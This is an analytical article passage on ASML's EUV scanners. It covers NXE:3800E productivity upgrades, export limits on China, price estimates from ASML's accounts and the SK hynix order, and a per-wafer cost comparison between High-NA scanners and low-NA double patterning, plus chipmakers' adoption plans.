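
### More wafers from existing machines

Productivity upgrades are the quickest way to ease the shortage, because they add output without a new scanner. In April 2026, ASML said that the upgrade from 220 to 230 wafers per hour was available immediately for every NXE:3800E.

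An extra 10 wafers per hour is a gain of 4.5%. A hundred upgraded scanners would together gain 1,000 wafers per hour at their rated speed, as much as four or five new machines. The earlier upgrade from 195 to 220 wafers per hour added more capacity, with nine upgrades adding about as much as one new scanner. A factory gains the full amount only if the scanners are its bottleneck.

ASML's revenue reflects the demand for these upgrades. Installed Base Management, its service and upgrade business, brought in €2.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That was about €300 million more than forecast, which ASML (2026) attributed to customers wanting more productivity. The figure rose to €3.3 billion in the third quarter. This total includes service, although Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, describes it all as upgrade sales.

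Faster new models will help too. If ASML delivered 110 scanners in 2028, all NXE:3800Fs at 260 wafers per hour, they would add twice as much rated capacity as 65 NXE:3800Es at 220. The increase will be smaller if some of that year's machines are still NXE:3800Es.

### Export restrictions

ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to China. According to Tom's Hardware, exports have been blocked since 2019 under US pressure, even though Chinese customers had already placed orders. The restriction covers every EUV model, so it applied to the NXE:3800E from the start.

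China can still buy many of ASML's DUV machines. Since late 2023, the Dutch government has required export licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners, and in September 2024 it extended the requirement to the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML is also not allowed to improve the overlay of scanners already in China or raise their throughput by more than 1%, so the upgrades that ease shortages elsewhere are largely unavailable there. Even so, ASML expects China to provide around 20% of its sales in 2026.

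Without EUV, Chinese chipmakers have to use more DUV exposures. SMIC, the largest of them, has made 7nm-class chips for Huawei this way. According to Tom's Hardware, a 7nm process takes up to 34 patterning steps with DUV alone, compared with nine with EUV.

The EUV shortage therefore comes entirely from demand outside China. Chinese orders could affect it only indirectly, because the DUV scanners ASML sells there also need ZEISS optics.

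## What it costs, and when a High-NA tool is the better buy

ASML publishes no list price for the NXE:3800E. Press reports, including Tom's Hardware's roadmap article, usually put the price at about $180 million, but ASML's accounts suggest it is closer to $270 million.

### What customers pay for an NXE:3800E

In the notes to its annual report, ASML (2025) breaks down its system sales by technology. Dividing revenue by the number of machines gives an average for each year:

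| Year | Low-NA (NXE) systems | Average revenue | High-NA (EXE) systems | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | €172 million | none | – |
| 2024 | 42 | €187 million | 2 | €233 million |
| 2025 | 44 | €237 million | 4 | €289 million |

ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025 for a total of €11.6 billion. Tom's Hardware reports only two High-NA machines for that year, but ASML (2026) gave that number for the fourth quarter alone.

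At the exchange rate of March 2026, about 1.15 dollars to the euro, the low-NA average for 2025 comes to $274 million. The press figure of $180 million is €156 million at that rate, less than the average for any of the three years. That figure fits the older NXE:3600D better, because ASML shipped no NXE:3800E in 2023 and the average for that year was about $186 million at the exchange rate of the time.

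These averages include installation and the factory options ordered with the machine, and every system comes with a 12-month warranty. Volume discounts lower the average. The 2025 figure also mixes models, because ASML was still delivering some NXE:3600Ds in the first half of the year. If ten of the 44 machines were NXE:3600Ds at the 2023 average price, the other 34 would have averaged about €257 million each.

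Later upgrades are a separate expense, which ASML books as service revenue. According to ASML's *Financial performance*, work on NXE:3800Es in the field moved a substantial part of EUV revenue out of system sales in 2025. A customer that received an early machine at 195 wafers per hour and later upgraded it to 220 therefore paid more in total than the average system price suggests.

Average revenue per low-NA scanner rose by 38% between 2023 and 2025, and rated throughput rose by 37.5% from the NXE:3600D to the full-specification NXE:3800E. ASML seems to charge about the same for capacity as before, roughly €1.1 million for each wafer per hour. The two percentages match so closely partly by chance, because the revenue average covers a mix of models, but the match suggests that the faster machine saves its owner floor space and staff more than capital.

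SK hynix's March 2026 order provides a second check on the price per machine. Seok reports the contract value in the company's filing as €6,913.4 million, or 11.95 trillion won, which Kim (2026), in *SK Hynix*, converts to $7.97 billion. Bernstein analyst David Dao puts the order at about 30 machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix places record $8 billion order for ASML EUV lithography machines*. At that count, each machine would cost about €230 million, or about $263 million using Tom's Hardware's total of $7.9 billion.

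This average agrees well with ASML's accounts, but it is weaker evidence than they are. Dao may have reached his count by dividing the contract value by an assumed price, in which case the average is just that price again. With 26 machines, the number he had previously forecast, the average would be €266 million. The contract also covers installation and modifications, and it could include a few High-NA scanners.

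### The High-NA alternative

ASML's High-NA scanners have a resolution of about 8 nm, compared with 13 nm for the NXE:3800E. Their larger aperture allows the finer resolution but complicates the optics.

A wider cone of light at the wafer requires a wider cone at the mask. The mask is a mirror, so light has to strike it at a slant to keep the incoming and outgoing beams apart, and wider beams need a steeper slant. *The High NA EUV exposure tool* (van Schoot, Lok and colleagues, 2023) shows that with the usual fourfold reduction, some light would reach the mask at about 18 degrees. The mask's coating reflects well only up to about 11 degrees.

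A stronger reduction narrows the cone at the mask. In 2013 ASML and ZEISS considered a 0.5 NA design with a quarter-size field, whose throughput was too low, and a 0.45 NA design with a full field, which offered too little improvement over 0.33. A year later they realised that the two directions of the image have different requirements, because the light slants in only one of them. The EXE optics therefore shrink the pattern eightfold in the scanning direction and fourfold across it. A standard mask has a usable area of 104 by 132 millimetres, so the field on the wafer measures 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the usual size. To make up for the smaller field, ASML had to roughly double the acceleration of the wafer stage and quadruple that of the mask stage.

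Half a field covers 429 square millimetres. Large processors for AI data centres can be close to twice that size, so a chipmaker has to print each High-NA layer of such a chip from two masks whose images meet in the middle, which is called stitching. Wires must continue across the seam, where the two images overlap slightly and each mask's border reflects stray light into the other's pattern. The Belgian research institute imec tested stitching on a low-NA scanner with lines at pitches down to 24 nm. The lines connected, but their width varied more near the seam.

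Designers can avoid stitching by arranging a chip to fit within the half field, an option that ASML (2026) and Intel both promote. Chipmakers must also align High-NA layers with layers printed by low-NA scanners, which have full-size fields. Van Schoot and colleagues imitated this combination on two low-NA machines and measured overlay errors of 0.6 to 0.8 nm after correction, within their 1.1 nm limit.

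Stitching also slows the scanner. Tom's Hardware gives these rates:

| Model | Period | Wafers per hour without stitching | With stitching |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXE:5000 | 2023–2024 | 110 | 75 |
| EXE:5200B | 2025–2026 | 175 | 135 |
| EXE:5200C | 2027–2028 | 190 | 160 |
| EXE:5200D | 2029–2030 | ≥195 | ≥175 |

On the EXE:5200B, stitching adds about six seconds per wafer, presumably because the scanner has to change masks. This lowers throughput by 23%, and ASML expects to reduce the loss to about 10% on the EXE:5200D.

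Other published rates for the EXE:5000 are higher. Van Schoot and colleagues listed a target of 150 wafers per hour. Braun, in *With ASML's New EXE Generation, High-NA EUVL is Ready for Practical Use*, reports 185 under ideal conditions, which probably assumes a much lower dose. Fouquet has said the EXE:5200B is 60% more productive than its predecessor, which fits an increase from 110 to 175 wafers per hour.

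Press reports put the price of an EXE:5200B at about $380 million. ASML's average revenue per High-NA system in 2025 was lower, at about $333 million, but ASML doesn't say how many of the four systems were EXE:5200Bs. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the first EXE:5200B had shipped only by July of that year, and ASML records revenue from a new model only after the customer has accepted it. The average therefore probably includes some of the older, slower machines, so $380 million remains plausible.

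### The cost of printing one dense layer

A chipmaker with a layer too fine for a single low-NA exposure can expose it twice on an NXE:3800E or once on an EXE:5200B. Spreading a machine's purchase price over the wafers it exposes in five years gives an estimate of the cost of scanner time, assuming the machine runs around the clock at 75% of its rated throughput.

An NXE:3800E averaging 165 wafers per hour would complete about 7.2 million exposures in five years (43,800 hours). At $263 million per scanner, each exposure would cost $36.40.

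| Method | Scanner price | Rated wafers per hour | Scanner cost per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two low-NA exposures | $180 million | 220 | $50 |
| Two low-NA exposures | $263 million | 220 | $73 |
| One High-NA exposure | $380 million | 175 | $66 |
| High-NA with stitching | $380 million | 135 | $86 |

For small chips, which tool is cheaper depends on the price of the low-NA scanner. Without stitching, High-NA is cheaper if an NXE:3800E costs more than about $239 million. The estimates from ASML's accounts and the SK hynix order are above that level, while the press figure is well below it. With stitching, the threshold rises to about $310 million, and low-NA is cheaper on all three estimates.

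A layer that needs only one low-NA exposure costs $36 on the NXE:3800E and $66 on a High-NA scanner. The High-NA scanner can pay for itself only on the few layers that would otherwise need several exposures.

The 75% assumption is generous, because it is close to what the best NXE:3600Ds achieved over a day or a week, and typical scanners did much less. At half that output, all the costs in the table would double but their order would stay the same, if both types of scanner fell short equally. But a new High-NA machine may well have more downtime than a mature low-NA one.

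### What the comparison leaves out

The two throughput ratings are for different doses. At the 50 mJ/cm² used to rate the EXE:5200B, the NXE:3800E would probably manage only 155 to 165 wafers per hour. Two exposures would then cost $97 to $103 at the higher scanner price, which is more than High-NA costs even with stitching. At $180 million per scanner, the two exposures would cost $66 to $71, about the same as one High-NA exposure.

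This adjustment may be too large, because each half of a double-patterned layer has wider spacing and may need a lower dose than the complete pattern. To compare doses for the same pattern, van Schoot and colleagues printed contact holes with a half-pitch of 16 nm on a research tool in Berkeley, once with settings that imitated low-NA optics and once with settings that imitated High-NA optics. The High-NA settings reduced local variation in hole size by 28% and needed 9% less dose (57.5 instead of 63.0 mJ/cm²), which allows faster exposure.

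Double patterning also has costs outside the scanner: a second mask, extra etching and deposition, and chips lost to misalignment. For a chip that needs no stitching, double patterning saves at most $16 of scanner time per wafer, and only if the low-NA scanner costs as little as $180 million. If the extra steps and lost chips cost more than that, High-NA is still cheaper.

High-NA also has other drawbacks. Its shallower depth of focus requires thinner resist, which makes etching harder, and existing factory buildings need changes to house the machine. According to Intel, an EXE:5200B weighs 150 tonnes and takes 250 engineers six months to assemble. When a chip needs stitching, it needs a second mask, so High-NA loses one of its advantages over double patterning.

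### SemiAnalysis's objection and ASML's case

According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm SemiAnalysis argues that low-NA scanners can match the 8 nm resolution of High-NA through double patterning, and that this may still cost less than a single High-NA exposure. The estimates above support this argument when chips are large enough to need stitching. For smaller chips, it holds only if the NXE:3800E costs much less than ASML's accounts suggest, or if the hidden costs of High-NA exceed those of double patterning.

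ASML bases its case for High-NA on the number of process steps. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel found High-NA could replace three low-NA exposures with one and reduce the other mask-related steps by a similar proportion. Three low-NA exposures would cost $75 to $109 in scanner time, depending on the machine's price, compared with $66 for one unstitched High-NA exposure. The argument is therefore strongest for the finest layers, where two low-NA exposures aren't enough.

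A large price cut for High-NA seems unlikely in the near term. ASML says sales of its High-NA (EXE) systems lowered its gross margin in 2025, so it earns a smaller margin on them than on the rest of its business.

### What each chipmaker has decided

TSMC has chosen not to use High-NA for its A16 and A14 processes, and senior executive Kevin Zhang has said the company will adopt it when it brings a measurable benefit. TSMC already has one EXE:5000 for research. In September 2026, TSMC and ASML (2026) announced that TSMC would use High-NA in high-volume production from 2030. TSMC expects the number of High-NA layers to grow after that as transistors become more complex. The 2030 date fits SemiAnalysis's forecast that TSMC would wait until its A10 process, around 2029 or 2030.

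Intel was the first to use High-NA in volume production, and since 2026 has used it for selected layers of some Panther Lake processors made on 18A. By September, its High-NA scanners had processed more than a million wafers, including those used for testing and research. Intel reports that the processors made with High-NA perform at least as well as those with comparable layers made on NXE scanners.

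This use of High-NA doesn't show that it is cheaper, because Intel had already bought its first EXE scanners for development. Naga Chandrasekaran, who helps run Intel's contract chipmaking business, said that qualifying them for 18A let the company get more output from its existing machines. When low-NA scanners are scarce, that is a good reason to use a High-NA machine even for layers that an NXE:3800E could print.

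Intel's next process, 14A, will be a better test. Intel plans to use High-NA for the most critical layers and to begin risk production, an early stage before full volume, in 2027. Van Gerven notes that Intel also offers a version of 14A that uses only low-NA scanners and requires no change to the chip design. This gives Intel a fallback if High-NA proves too expensive or unreliable.

Techzine's *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months* (2026) contrasts Intel's early adoption of High-NA with its decision more than a decade ago to stay with DUV while TSMC invested in EUV. Intel lost its lead as a result. The choice is less stark now because double patterning lets TSMC reach similar line widths with machines it already owns.

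Samsung received its first EXE:5200B in October 2025 and expected a second in the first half of 2026 for its 1.4nm logic process. But its firmest production plan is for DRAM, where Samsung and ASML (2026) say it will introduce High-NA into volume production by 2028. SK hynix installed a High-NA scanner at its Icheon factory in September 2025 and is also aiming for 2028, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026).

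DRAM suits High-NA well because the chips are much smaller than half a field and need no stitching. Memory makers can therefore expect each exposure to cost $66, as in the comparison above, while a company making the largest AI processors can expect $86.

### Larger masks

ASML wants to remove the half-field penalty by introducing larger masks. The new format measures 6 by 12 inches, up from the standard 6 by 6, according to *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* (Shilov, 2026). The pattern's length would double to 264 millimetres, which the eightfold reduction would shrink to 33, so High-NA scanners could print a full 26 by 33 millimetre field without stitching.

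With larger masks, High-NA scanners would also need about half as many sweeps to cover a wafer, so the stages would spend less time turning around. Marco Pieters, ASML's chief technology officer, expects productivity to rise by 40%. That increase would bring the EXE:5200B to 245 wafers per hour and its scanner cost to about $47 per wafer, if its price stayed at $380 million. Two exposures on low-NA scanners priced at $263 million each would then cost much more. The High-NA scanner's price will probably rise, though, because it will need a mask stage that can move a larger, heavier mask just as precisely.

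ASML and TSMC aim to have a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and scanners ready for production by 2033. Intel and Samsung also support the change, but only TSMC gave a schedule (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). SK hynix was still considering whether to join. The industry has used six-inch masks for decades, so suppliers will have to adapt their materials, design software and handling equipment before chipmakers can switch.

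The larger masks will arrive too late to affect most purchases made now. A High-NA scanner installed in 2027 and depreciated over five years would be fully depreciated in 2032, a year before the target date for those masks. Its buyer therefore has to justify the price while printing half-size fields, which is easiest for small chips whose finest layers would each need two or more exposures on an NXE:3800E.
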